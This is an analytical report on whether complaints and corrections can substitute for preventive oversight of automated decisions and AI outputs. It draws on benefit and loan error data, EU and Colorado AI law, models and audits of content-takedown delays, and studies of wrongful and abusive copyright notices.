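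The 94% figure for unreported drug side effects shouldn't be used as an estimate for AI, though it does suggest that trained people with a form to fill in can still leave nearly all side effects unreported. Tracing the cause is difficult in both cases, since a rash might come from the drug, the illness or something the patient ate. But a doctor is trained to recognise side effects and has the patient in front of her, whereas a rejected job applicant sees almost nothing of how the employer's software works. This would make reporting less complete for AI. On the other hand, a doctor gains nothing personally from filling in the form, while a person refused benefits may get them back, which would encourage reporting. The 11.5% appeal rate in Medicare Advantage may partly reflect this incentive.

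The two kinds of report also have different purposes. A drug authority collects reports to discover whether a drug is dangerous, so it doesn't need to hear from everyone harmed. If 1% of victims report independently and the same fault harms 500 people, the chance that at least one of them reports it is over 99%. But a single report may look like an isolated mistake, and it helps the other 499 only if someone recognises the pattern and looks for them. Nobody does this under an ordinary appeals system, so the 99% of victims who don't report get nothing.

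### Discrimination that no complainant can see

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally good finances apply for loans. The bank's program approves 700 of the men and 600 of the women. If it had treated the women as it treated the men, it would have refused 300 of them instead of 400, so 100 of the refusals were due to bias.

None of the 400 refused women can tell whether she is one of the 100 who were refused because of the bias. A randomly chosen woman from the 400 has a one in four chance of being among them. She sees only her own refusal and the reasons given for it, which may all be true of her. To find out more, she would need to know what happened to the other 1,999 applicants, and the bank has no reason to tell her. A better complaints form won't fix this, because the failure is at the first of the four steps.

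Adding up the complaints doesn't necessarily help either. If 10% of the 300 refused men complain but only 5% of the 400 refused women do, the bank receives 30 complaints from men and 20 from women. Anyone judging by the complaints would conclude that the program was harder on men.

Reversing one woman's refusal also leaves the program unchanged. To find the bias, someone has to compare outcomes between groups, which requires knowing who belongs to each. But European data protection law restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnicity and health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, therefore lets developers and users of AI systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards such as deleting it afterwards. For developers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many automated decisions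 about people, the AI Act already links this permission to a duty to look for bias. The amendment permits other developers and users to process the data but does not require them to look for bias.

### Finding harm without a complaint

Defenders of correction can reply that an audit, in which someone re-examines a sample of past decisions, doesn't have to wait for victims. It is still reactive correction, but its coverage doesn't depend on the four steps. In Michigan, a random sample of 200 of the 53,633 cases would very probably have put the error rate between 89% and 97%. A few caseworkers could have reviewed that many cases within weeks of the system's launch.

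Audits are much worse at finding rare faults than common ones. If a program makes a disastrous mistake in one decision out of 1,000, a random sample of 200 decisions has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. A complaint may well be the first sign of such a fault, particularly if the mistake is so bad that the victim is sure to notice. Companies need both audits and complaints because they find different faults.

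An auditor also has to know what the right decision would have been. In a benefits case, the claimant's file may show this. But when a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the auditor can't directly count the program's mistakes, though they can check whether it followed its rules and treated groups alike. Auditing requires logs, which are stored records of what information the program received, which version was running and what it decided. With good logs, an operator that discovers a fault can find everyone it affected, including those who never complained.

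The other part of the reply is to make companies report serious incidents to the authorities. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must then investigate and take corrective action.

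Wrongly refusing one person a loan probably doesn't count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Discrimination could count as such a breach, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague.

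A bigger weakness is that the deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of an incident. A company that never compares its approval rates for men and women has nothing to report, and it might even prefer not to check. A reporting duty adds a lot to coverage only if the company also has to monitor its system, as the AI Act requires of high-risk developers.

### What the law requires in December 2026

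Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the December 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could in principle use an older credit-scoring program for years without these duties ever applying to its developer.

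It is less clear whether incident reporting has been postponed. In the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73, on incident reporting, is elsewhere, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when the EU institutions agreed on the delay, listed incident reporting and record-keeping among the rules for high-risk systems that would be postponed. The firm may be right in practice, because the provision that defines high-risk systems is itself postponed, and without it Article 73 has little to apply to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, companies still had no final guidance in July on how to report incidents. The European Commission has until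 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. That part of the Act has applied since August 2025. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

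Colorado has moved from prevention towards correction. Its 2024 AI Act would have made companies assess the impact of their systems, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that drops this requirement (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new law applies when automated technology materially influences decisions about things such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance or public benefits.

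Much of the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) reads like an attempt to raise the pass rates at the four steps. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an automated decision-making system and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, to explain the system's role in plain language. People can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Companies must keep records for at least three years. But the law gives people no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The rights also belong to individuals, who can't detect group discrimination from their own case, however well the company explains it.

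The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it.

### Can correction replace prevention for automated decisions?

Correction after the fact can often replace preventive oversight for a single wrong decision about money. The operator knows who received the decision, can decide the case again from its records, and can usually pay what it owes. But the result depends on how many wrong decisions the operator learns about. Suppose it acts on 90% of valid complaints and a reversal undoes 90% of the harm. If it learns about only 10% of wrong decisions, correction avoids only 8% of the harm. If it uses its logs to find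 everyone affected by a fault, that share approaches 100% and correction avoids about 81%. Colorado's explanations and human reviews would help, but an operator that relies on them alone will probably miss most of its mistakes. It should also audit random samples from the start and reopen old cases when appeals succeed unusually often.

Some decisions do too much damage before anyone can reverse them. A patient waiting for chemotherapy may get worse before winning an appeal, and a family may lose its home while the state takes its wages. Human approval before such decisions take effect is worth its drawbacks. Michigan kept using MiDAS after 2015 but required a person to verify each fraud finding. This check delays some correct accusations, but only a few when 93% of accusations are false.

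Group discrimination also needs preventive oversight, since its victims can't report it. A bank can test its program on past applications from men and women with similar finances before it refuses any real customers. It can then make the same comparison on live decisions to catch whatever the test missed.

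## How much harm is done before a takedown?

Suppose someone posts a sexual deepfake of a woman at 9 a.m. on a Monday. A friend recognises her on Thursday, she reports the image at 9 p.m. that day, and the platform deletes it at 9 a.m. on Saturday. The latency, the time from publication to removal, is 120 hours. It took 84 hours for the woman to find out and report the image, and another 36 for the platform to delete it.

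The platform would have met the US deadline for intimate images, because the Take It Down Act's 48 hours start only when a valid request arrives. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) describes a similar 48-hour rule in an amendment to the UK's Crime and Policing Bill. Even if the platform had deleted the image as soon as she reported it, people could already have seen it for three and a half days.

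How much harm removal can still prevent at that point depends on how quickly the harm builds up. The earlier comparison between complaints and a filter used an invented value of 90% for harm reduction (χ), the share of harm that removal still avoids. The real figure seems to be far lower on fast-moving social media.

### How one post breeds others

*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models the spread of a harmful post as a chain reaction. The post prompts replies and reposts, some of which are also harmful and can prompt more. The average number of harmful posts that one harmful post directly generates if nobody removes it is *n\**, which works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. In the model, *n\** is below 1, so each generation is smaller than the one before and the chain eventually dies out.

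If *n\** is 0.8, one post leads on average to 0.8 direct offspring, 0.64 posts in the next generation, 0.51 in the one after that, and so on. Counting the original, these add up to 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 posts.

Now suppose the platform removes every harmful post at a time Δ after it appears. By then each post has generated only *n\*Δ* direct offspring, so the total falls to 1/(1 − *n\*Δ*). Harm reduction is the share of the original total that removal avoids:

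**χ = 1 − (1 − n\*)/(1 − n\*Δ) = (n\* − n\*Δ)/(1 − n\*Δ)**

Suppose a platform removes a post when 90% of its direct offspring already exist. With *n\** at 0.8, *n\*Δ* is 0.72, and χ is 0.08/0.28, or about 29%. With *n\** at 0.4, *n\*Δ* is 0.36, and χ is 0.04/0.64, or about 6%. The platform acts equally late in both cases, but it avoids nearly five times as large a share of the harm from the more viral post.

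This happens because the reduction compounds. Removal cuts the first generation by only 10%, but the missing posts have no offspring, and the platform also removes the posts that do appear. By the tenth generation there are only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, as many posts as there would have been without removal. A chain with an *n\** of 0.8 has many more of its posts in these later generations than a chain with an *n\** of 0.4, which has almost none there.

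Part of the difference comes from how Schneider and Rizoiu count harm. They describe χ as the share of harmful offspring avoided, but their formula also counts the original post, which removal can't undo. Even instant removal therefore gives a χ of only *n\**, which is 80% for the first post and 40% for the second. If only the offspring count as harm, χ rises from 29% to about 36% for the first post and from 6% to about 16% for the second. Removal still prevents a larger share of the harm from viral content, though by a smaller margin.

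The result also depends on the platform finding and removing every harmful descendant as quickly as the original. If it removes only the reported post, χ for the viral post falls from 29% to 8%.

### What removal after 24 hours achieves

To turn a removal time into a value for χ, Schneider and Rizoiu use a post's *half-life*, the time it takes to generate half of its direct offspring. They cite half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter (now X), 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. A day's delay therefore matters much more on Twitter than on YouTube.

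They then fitted their model to tweets posted in the second half of 2022 under two hashtags that researchers and journalists had linked to harmful content. The 479,051 posts under #climatescam were about climate change denial, and the 278,899 under #americafirst and a variant of it were about nationalist politics. In a typical #climatescam discussion, *n\** was 0.75 and the half-life was about seven and a half minutes. For #americafirst, the figures were 0.44 and 14 minutes.

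Removal after 24 hours gave a χ of 29% for #climatescam and 13% for #americafirst. Removal this late still had an effect because Schneider and Rizoiu use a *heavy-tailed* curve, on which activity drops steeply at first and then fades very slowly. With their values, about 14% of the direct offspring of a #climatescam post appear more than a day after it, although 24 hours is about 190 half-lives for that hashtag. If the rate of new offspring instead halved every seven and a half minutes, practically none would be left to prevent after a day.

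The 24-hour values in the table are theirs, and the rest follow from putting the same typical values into their formulas:

| Removal of each post after | χ for #climatescam | χ for #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 75% | 44% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 48 hours | 26% | 12% |
| 6 days | 21% | 10% |
| 31 days | 15% | 7% |

For both hashtags, more harm is done in the first hour than in the rest of the first day. Removing #climatescam posts after 24 hours instead of 48 would prevent only three percentage points more of the harm. The estimates in the bottom rows are the least certain because they depend on how the remaining activity declines long after most of it has ended.

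These are estimates of what removal would have done, since Schneider and Rizoiu didn't observe any removals. They also assumed that harmful posts spread in the same way as harmless ones under the same hashtag. If outrage makes harmful posts spread faster, removing them after a day would prevent less of the harm. χ also varied across individual #climatescam discussions, from about 15% to 50%.

A study of real removals on Facebook got similar results. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called *prevented dissemination*. It compares the engagement (likes, shares, comments and so on) a post had received when it disappeared with the total a model predicts it would eventually have received. The researchers followed 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023, checking them every few hours.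 According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), posts typically received half of their engagement within three hours and 83.5% within 48 hours. Removal prevented only 24% to 30% of the engagement that the removed posts would have had.

Most of the removed posts were spam, so the results may not apply to a deepfake or a false accusation. But an earlier study of US news sources on Facebook, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), found that removing posts after a median of 21 hours prevented 21.2% of their predicted engagement. The study covered the period around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Removal didn't become more effective at first during the crisis, and the figures changed only after six days, by which time Facebook had made two announcements about its moderation.

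If χ is 29%, the complaint system in the earlier comparison would avoid only about 21% of the harm (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.29), instead of 65%.

### How long illegal posts stay up in Europe

A removal after 24 hours is quick by the standards of European data. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send the European Commission a record of each moderation decision, and the Commission publishes these records in a database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the 2024 records in which five platforms gave illegality as the reason for acting. The time between the posting and removal dates in each record is the full delay, including the time before anyone complained.

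The curve fitted for each platform gives the share of posts still online after *t* days as e^(−t/τ), where *τ*, the expected delay, is the average time a post stays up.

| Platform | Records | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

Truong and colleagues call these estimates optimistic, because more posts stayed up for very long periods than the curve predicts. The database also leaves out illegal posts that no platform removed.

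The ranking of platforms is of limited use because copyright violations make up 92% of YouTube's records, and an old music video reported years after it was posted can raise the average. YouTube's expected time to removal was 12 days for hate speech and 36 days for defamation. TikTok's was 5 days for defamation and 6 days for intimate images shared without consent. For the kinds of harm that matter most with AI outputs, days or weeks may therefore be a better guide than YouTube's overall figure of 286 days, though the database doesn't show which posts were AI-generated.

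Platforms also decide for themselves what to label illegal, and they rarely use the label. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof et al., 2024) examined 131 million records from ten days in November 2023, covering shops and app stores as well as social media. In 99.8% of them, the platform cited its own terms of service instead of the law.

Kaushal and colleagues also found a mean delay of 3.9 days for content posted after the database opened in September 2023, against 457.9 days for older content. They suggest that platforms may have become faster, partly to prepare for the new law. But the newer posts could have been online for at most about two months when they collected their data, while older posts could have been up for years. The two averages would differ greatly even if moderation hadn't sped up, so 3.9 days probably underestimates the typical delay.

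### A simulation of faster and slower removal

Truong and colleagues had no access to the illegal posts, so they used a simulation to estimate the effect of the delays. It contains about 10,000 accounts connected by 1.8 million follower links taken from real Twitter data. At each step, an account may write a new message, reshare one from its feed or do nothing. Accounts prefer to reshare messages that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new messages are illegal. Each illegal message has the same chance of removal at every step, which the researchers set to produce the average delay they want to test. A removed message disappears from every feed.

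The researchers ran the simulation 70 times without removal and 70 times with it, for expected removal delays between two hours and about two years, and compared three outcomes. Prevalence is the share of illegal content in people's feeds, impressions are the number of times people see illegal content, and reach is the number of different people who see at least one illegal item.

When the expected delay was under nine hours, impressions, reach and prevalence all fell by about 95% to 100%. At one day, impressions and reach fell by only about 60%. The reduction in prevalence declined more slowly as delays grew, but it was negligible by 46 days. The estimated delays for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are all longer than 46 days, so removal on those platforms would hardly reduce the amount of illegal content in circulation. The delays for TikTok and Facebook are short enough that removal still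 does some good.

The results barely changed when the researchers altered the amount of illegal content, concentrated it among fewer users or replaced the network with an artificial one. But they assumed that illegal messages are as appealing as legal ones. If people find illegal content more engaging, the simulation may understate the damage from delay. The simulated accounts also see only what the people they follow have shared, whereas real platforms recommend posts from strangers, which could spread a harmful image faster.

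### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that removal can work even on a platform as fast as Twitter, while Truong and colleagues conclude that it largely fails. Yet for removal after about a day, Truong and colleagues report the better result, a 60% fall in exposure, compared with Schneider and Rizoiu's χ of 13% to 29%.

The conclusions differ mainly because the studies use different removal delays. Schneider and Rizoiu estimate the effect of removing harmful posts 24 hours after publication, which they treat as the EU's deadline. But such a deadline would run from the notice, so their estimate applies only if somebody reports each post at once. The Digital Services Act also doesn't set a number of hours, and only requires removal "expeditiously". Truong and colleagues use the delays that platforms recorded, which range from days to months. Removal can therefore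 be useful after a day but still fail in practice because it usually takes much longer.

"One day" also means different things in the two models. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, every post stays up for exactly 24 hours. In the simulation, one day is an average, so half of the illegal messages are gone within about 17 hours, and some disappear almost immediately, before many people see them. Removing a message in the simulation also deletes it from all feeds at once, while in the other model each new post stays up for its own full 24 hours. Both differences make removal look more effective in the simulation.

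The studies also measure different outcomes. Schneider and Rizoiu count harmful posts, including the original, which removal can't prevent. Truong and colleagues measure what appears in feeds and who sees it, and that exposure can fall almost to zero.

The Facebook measurements support the lower estimates. Removal at a median of 21 hours prevented only 21.2% of engagement with real posts, so a 60% reduction from an average delay of one day is probably too optimistic for a platform with a fast feed. However, the Facebook figure doesn't directly test either model, because it covers engagement with the removed posts but not what other people post in response. The simulation is more useful for showing that removal after weeks achieves little than for estimating the exact effect of removal within a day.

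### Where the time goes

By their own account, platforms act fairly quickly once someone reports a post. According to Truong and colleagues, most platforms' 2024 transparency reports give a median time of less than 24 hours from notice to action. Reports under German and Austrian law for 2022 put the share of illegal content removed within 24 hours at 80%. If illegal posts stay up for weeks but platforms usually respond within a day, most of the delay probably comes before anyone detects or reports the post.

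The evidence for this is indirect. Even with a median under 24 hours, a minority of cases could take months and pull up the average. The transparency reports also cover more than illegal content, and outsiders can't check the data behind them. The European database has only the dates of posting and removal. It would settle the matter if it also recorded when the platform first learned of each post, as Truong and colleagues recommend.

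Faster detection would require people or software to look for harmful posts before the victim does. The Digital Services Act gives a role to *trusted flaggers*, expert organisations that report illegal content. Schneider and Rizoiu suggest that flaggers should concentrate on posts with an *n\** above 0.8, where removal could still avoid more than half of the harm. Flaggers would have to recognise these highly viral posts before most of their offspring appear, and on Twitter they may have only minutes.

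### Copyright notices and intimate images

Averages from large platforms are a poor guide to the small websites where many intimate images end up. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the copyright notices that people send to have these images removed under section 512, the US takedown law. Victims who own the copyright use this law because it gives websites a legal reason to respond.

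The notices come from Lumen, a Harvard archive to which companies such as Google forward the takedown requests they receive. Li and colleagues took the web addresses listed in notices about intimate images and checked daily whether each page was still online and whether Google Search still listed it. They separated commercial requests, made by performers protecting work they sell, from non-commercial requests, which mostly concern private images shared without consent.

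Some pages were still online when the study ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out would make removal look too fast. The researchers therefore used *survival analysis*, a method from medical research. For each day after the notice, it calculates what share of the pages still online and under observation disappeared that day. Multiplying the shares that remained each day gives the share still online after any number of days. If 2% of the remaining pages disappeared each day, for example, about half would be gone after 34 days. Pages that outlasted the study are included for as long as the researchers observed them.

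In the version published in 2025, Google had removed more than half of the addresses in non-commercial requests from its search results within 48 hours. Websites had taken down only 5.39% of the pages in that time, and the median page stayed online for more than 45 days. (The first preprint, from 2024, gave different figures, including a much slower response by Google.)

Li and colleagues conclude that copyright law works badly for these victims. But the two figures don't show how Google and the websites respond to the same notice. The 45 days are counted from the notice to Google, and Lumen doesn't show whether the victim also contacted the website. Some people write to the website first and turn to Google after being ignored, so for them the true delay is longer than 45 days. Others may never have contacted the website. The 45 days are therefore better evidence of how long the image stays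 available than of how slowly websites handle complaints.

Removing the pictures from search results helps a victim whose name used to bring them up, because an employer or a new acquaintance is less likely to come across them. But anyone with the address can still open the page, and other websites can still copy the image. The sites that appeared most often in the non-commercial notices were small and may have little public reputation to protect.

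Other evidence suggests that the speed of a takedown depends heavily on the kind of complaint and who sends it. An older study of copyright complaints, summarised in Copyright Evidence's *Ibosiola et al. (2019b)*, found that 22% of reported addresses became inaccessible within four weeks. Specialist firms got websites shut down within a week in 53% of cases, compared with 8% for trade organisations. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that an audit of X with 50 AI-generated nude images found that copyright claims worked far faster than complaints under the platform's own nudity policy.

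### What a deadline can change

A legal deadline can shorten only the time between a report and the removal. If an image has been online for 30 days when the victim finds and reports it, and the platform would otherwise take five days to remove it, a 48-hour deadline cuts its total time online from 35 days to 32. If she finds and reports it within an hour, the same deadline cuts that time from just over five days to just over two. Deadlines therefore help most where victims or flaggers discover the harm quickly but the service responds slowly.

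Many services already respond within a day, so a 24-hour limit would mainly affect the slower ones. Germany used to give platforms a day to take down plainly illegal posts and a week for less clear cases, before the Digital Services Act replaced such limits with a vaguer duty. Fixed limits would do little about posts that stay up for months because nobody reports them, and short limits can lead platforms to remove lawful material too. A deadline also has little effect on a website that ignores the law or operates where American and European authorities can't reach it.

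Platforms could reduce the harm during a review without rushing the decision. Li and colleagues suggest hiding a reported intimate image until the platform decides whether to remove it. Truong and colleagues propose showing doubtful posts to fewer people in the meantime. Either step could take effect within minutes of a report and would be easy to undo if the complaint was wrong.

Late removal can still help the victim when χ is low. The models treat each post or view as equally harmful, but for a woman whose deepfake has already reached thousands of strangers, the most harmful view may be her employer's, six months later. Removing the image after a week would prevent that, even though most of the views had already happened.

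Some AI outputs also do harm much more steadily than a viral post. Suppose a chatbot falsely describes a man as a criminal, and 20 people a month would ask it about him for a year. If the company fixes the answer after one month, 220 of the 240 people never see the accusation, so χ is about 92%. A fix within two days of the first answer would raise χ to about 99%, but somebody would have to notice and report the accusation almost immediately.

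## How often do complaints remove the wrong material, and who abuses them?

Suppose a video site receives a copyright notice, and the employee who reads it is 99% sure the claim is false. If she leaves the video up and the claim is valid, the site loses its safe harbour for that video, and a US court can award the owner up to $150,000 per work. Even if only one owner in ten would sue and win that much, refusing the notice has an expected cost of $150 (1% × 10% × $150,000). Removing the video might cost the site a few dollars in advertising, so a company that only wanted to save money would remove it.

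Wrongful removal carries much less risk. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of copyright notices. They report that the sender of a fraudulent notice owes only provable losses, and that services routinely use their terms of service to protect themselves from users' claims. One service described each decision to reject a notice as "betting the company".

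Section 512 protects services from the uploader's claims if they follow the counter-notice procedure. Many don't follow it, because uploaders have few claims that could succeed anyway, according to *A First-Hand Look at the Messy Underbelly of DMCA 512(c) Takedowns* (Goldman, 2026). The document site Scribd had taken down a document uploaded by Goldman, a law professor. Ten days later, the agent who had sent the notice told him she might have included his document by mistake, but she couldn't check because Scribd had already removed it.

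Several services told Urban and colleagues that they resist false notices because users who feel badly treated will move to a competitor, and most said they also cared about their users' freedom to post. People still read the notices at most of the services, but the largest ones receive far too many for that.

### What the notices to Google contained

Urban and colleagues also checked the quality of the notices. They used data from Lumen, Harvard's archive of takedown requests, which received more than 108 million requests from May to October 2013. Of these, 99.8% involved Google's web search. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand, comparing the work each sender claimed to protect with the page it wanted removed. Software appeared to have generated every request in the sample.

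In 4.2% of the requests, the page plainly didn't match the work. An agent for the film studio Paramount, for example, claimed that a copy of *Anchorman* infringed *An Officer and a Gentleman*. The researchers judged 28.4% of requests questionable for other reasons. The most common fault, in 15.4% of requests, was failing to identify the work or the infringing material properly. Another 7.3% targeted material that might qualify as *fair use*, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying, and 2.3% weren't about copyright at all. Some senders were still reporting pages on Megaupload, a file-sharing site that had closed in January 2012.

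These mistakes probably did less damage than the percentages suggest. About 70% of the requests targeted sites for finding or sharing files, where much of the material is pirated. Only 0.3% targeted personal sites and blogs, and 0.1% targeted news sites. Paramount owns both of the films in the example, so the page may well have infringed its copyright anyway.

The researchers questioned 70.2% of a second sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, a much higher share than in the first sample. One person sent more than half of these requests, and none of hers concerned copyright. Without her requests, the share was still 36.8%. Individuals and small businesses sent most of the others, often about pictures on social media or blogs, where a mistake is more likely to remove something that a person made or wrote.

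Critics thought the press had greatly overstated these results. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that Google helped pay for the research, that nearly all the notices went to Google, and that the researchers interviewed nobody whose material a service had removed. It also accuses them of confusing clerical errors with abuse and of treating remixes and cover versions too readily as fair use. Google's own figures for 2011 show that it accepted 97.3% of requests.

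Some of these objections are right. Urban and colleagues acknowledge that notices to Google can't represent all notices, and a badly written notice can still point to a pirated film, so the 28.4% is not an estimate of wrongful removals. But the 97.3% doesn't refute it, because it measures how often Google complied with requests, not how often it should have. Even if every fair-use judgment was wrong, at least 21% of requests would still be questionable. The firmest result is the 4.2% of plain mismatches, which has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points and doesn't depend on judgments about fair use.

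Newer evidence is mixed. Daphne Keller, who used to handle removals at Google, surveyed research on wrongful takedowns for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Her survey includes a 2018 study of requests to remove 9,890 Israeli web addresses from Google's search results. Two-thirds had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from one abusive sender. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringements and only 5% probably didn't. Erickson and Kretschmer, who reviewed the academic literature, think accuracy has improved since Google gave regular senders structured web forms. But their own study of 1,839 music parodies on YouTube found that 40.8% had disappeared after four years, though copyright notices explain only some of those losses.

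Complaints can remove a small share of good material even when a high share of notices are wrong. If a site with a million lawful videos acts on 1,000 notices and 300 are wrong, 30% of its removals are mistakes, but it loses only 0.03% of its lawful videos. The earlier comparison between complaints and a filter assumed a loss of 0.1%, which may be too high for copyright. But that comparison values every good output equally, and people who send false notices on purpose choose the material they most want to hide.

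### How few people object

Hardly anyone uses the counter-notice, which is supposed to correct these mistakes. Only one of the services and copyright owners that Urban and colleagues questioned received more than a handful a year. One sender had submitted nearly 9,000 notices to Google and received seven counter-notices in two years. Two resulted from the sender's own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites that knew the sender wouldn't sue them there.

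More recent figures are just as low. In the first half of 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare acted on 54,357 copyright reports and received four counter-notices or appeals, according to its *Transparency Report*. Most of the reports may have been correct, but if even 1% were wrong, that would be about 540 mistakes, and fewer than one in a hundred of the people affected would have objected.

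Services gave Urban and colleagues several reasons why users rarely contest takedowns. Users know little about copyright and find the notices threatening. Filing a counter-notice risks a lawsuit from a company with much better lawyers, and it discloses the user's name and address to the complainant. One respondent knew of allegedly abusive men who had filed copyright complaints about their ex-wives' pictures to get the women's addresses. Even a successful objection takes at least ten business days, which may be too long for a small business or an election campaign. YouTube took down several of John McCain's campaign videos in October 2008, the month before the US presidential election.

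In a 2019 survey of 1,296 people, included in Keller's collection, only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they believed was mistaken, and women were less willing than men. Yet in a 2020 French government survey, 58% of people who had had an upload blocked said they had challenged the latest block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. The French respondents were describing platforms' own blocking decisions, which are often less frightening than legal notices, so the formal procedure itself may discourage people from challenging takedowns.

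The duty to pass complaints on to the person affected doesn't apply to search engines, so a publisher may not know that Google has stopped listing one of its pages. Similarly, nobody is told when a chatbot stops mentioning a subject.

### Sending baseless notices on purpose

Some researchers have tested services by sending them complaints that any careful reader would reject. In 2004, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted a famous 19th-century political essay whose copyright had long expired. It then complained to each provider under another name. Seven of the ten removed the essay.

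Oxford researchers sent British and American providers false copyright complaints about a passage on press freedom from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. The British provider removed it without question. The American one first asked for the formal statements that section 512 requires, including one under penalty of perjury. In India, Rishabh Dara sent various services increasingly unreasonable takedown requests, and some services removed material on clearly invalid grounds or took down things he hadn't mentioned.

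The Dutch test covered only ten providers, so the true rate of compliance could have been anywhere between about 35% and 93%. The tests are also old, and they show whether services check complaints, not how many real complaints are false. But if a service doesn't recognise that an essay more than a century old is free to copy, it is unlikely to do better with a disputed photograph.

### Deleted comments in Germany, France and Sweden

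Germany's former law on illegal posts, known as NetzDG, threatened large platforms with heavy fines if they repeatedly failed to remove them. *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free speech, examined whether such pressure leads platforms to delete too much. The researchers collected 1,276,731 comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in three countries and recorded which ones disappeared within two weeks in the summer of 2023. Lawyers then assessed the 43,497 deleted comments.

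| Country and platform | Comments deleted | Deleted comments that were lawful | Lawful deleted comments as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 11.3% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 0.4% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 3.9% |

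(The last column follows from multiplying the other two.)

The large shares of lawful comments don't show that platforms wrongly removed them all. Commenters can delete their own comments, as can whoever runs the page or channel, and the researchers couldn't tell who had deleted them. Spam is also usually lawful, and few people would want a platform to keep it. On the other hand, more than 56% of the deleted comments on average were plain expressions of opinion, with no insults or hatred.

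Complaints may not have caused many of these removals. Facebook's owner, Meta, said that it had itself found between 88.8% and 94.8% of the content it acted on in mid-2023. The think tank suggests that fear of NetzDG's fines may explain the German results, but German Facebook pages lost a smaller share of their comments than French ones did. The very high share of lawful comments among those removed in Germany could also mean that people there posted fewer illegal ones. Although the study provides good evidence that lawful speech often disappears from large platforms, its evidence about the causes is weak.

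### How people use false notices to hide criticism

A person who wants to hide a critical article can copy it to a new blog, backdate the copy and report the original as the infringement. This happened to Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank. Two notices to Google used the same odd phrases, so the think tank searched Lumen for them. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) reports 180 matching notices from what appeared to be invented companies with "Media Corporation" in their names. Journalists had already exposed a Spanish firm, Eliminalia, for selling this service on a large scale, but the think tank couldn't establish who was behind its own case.

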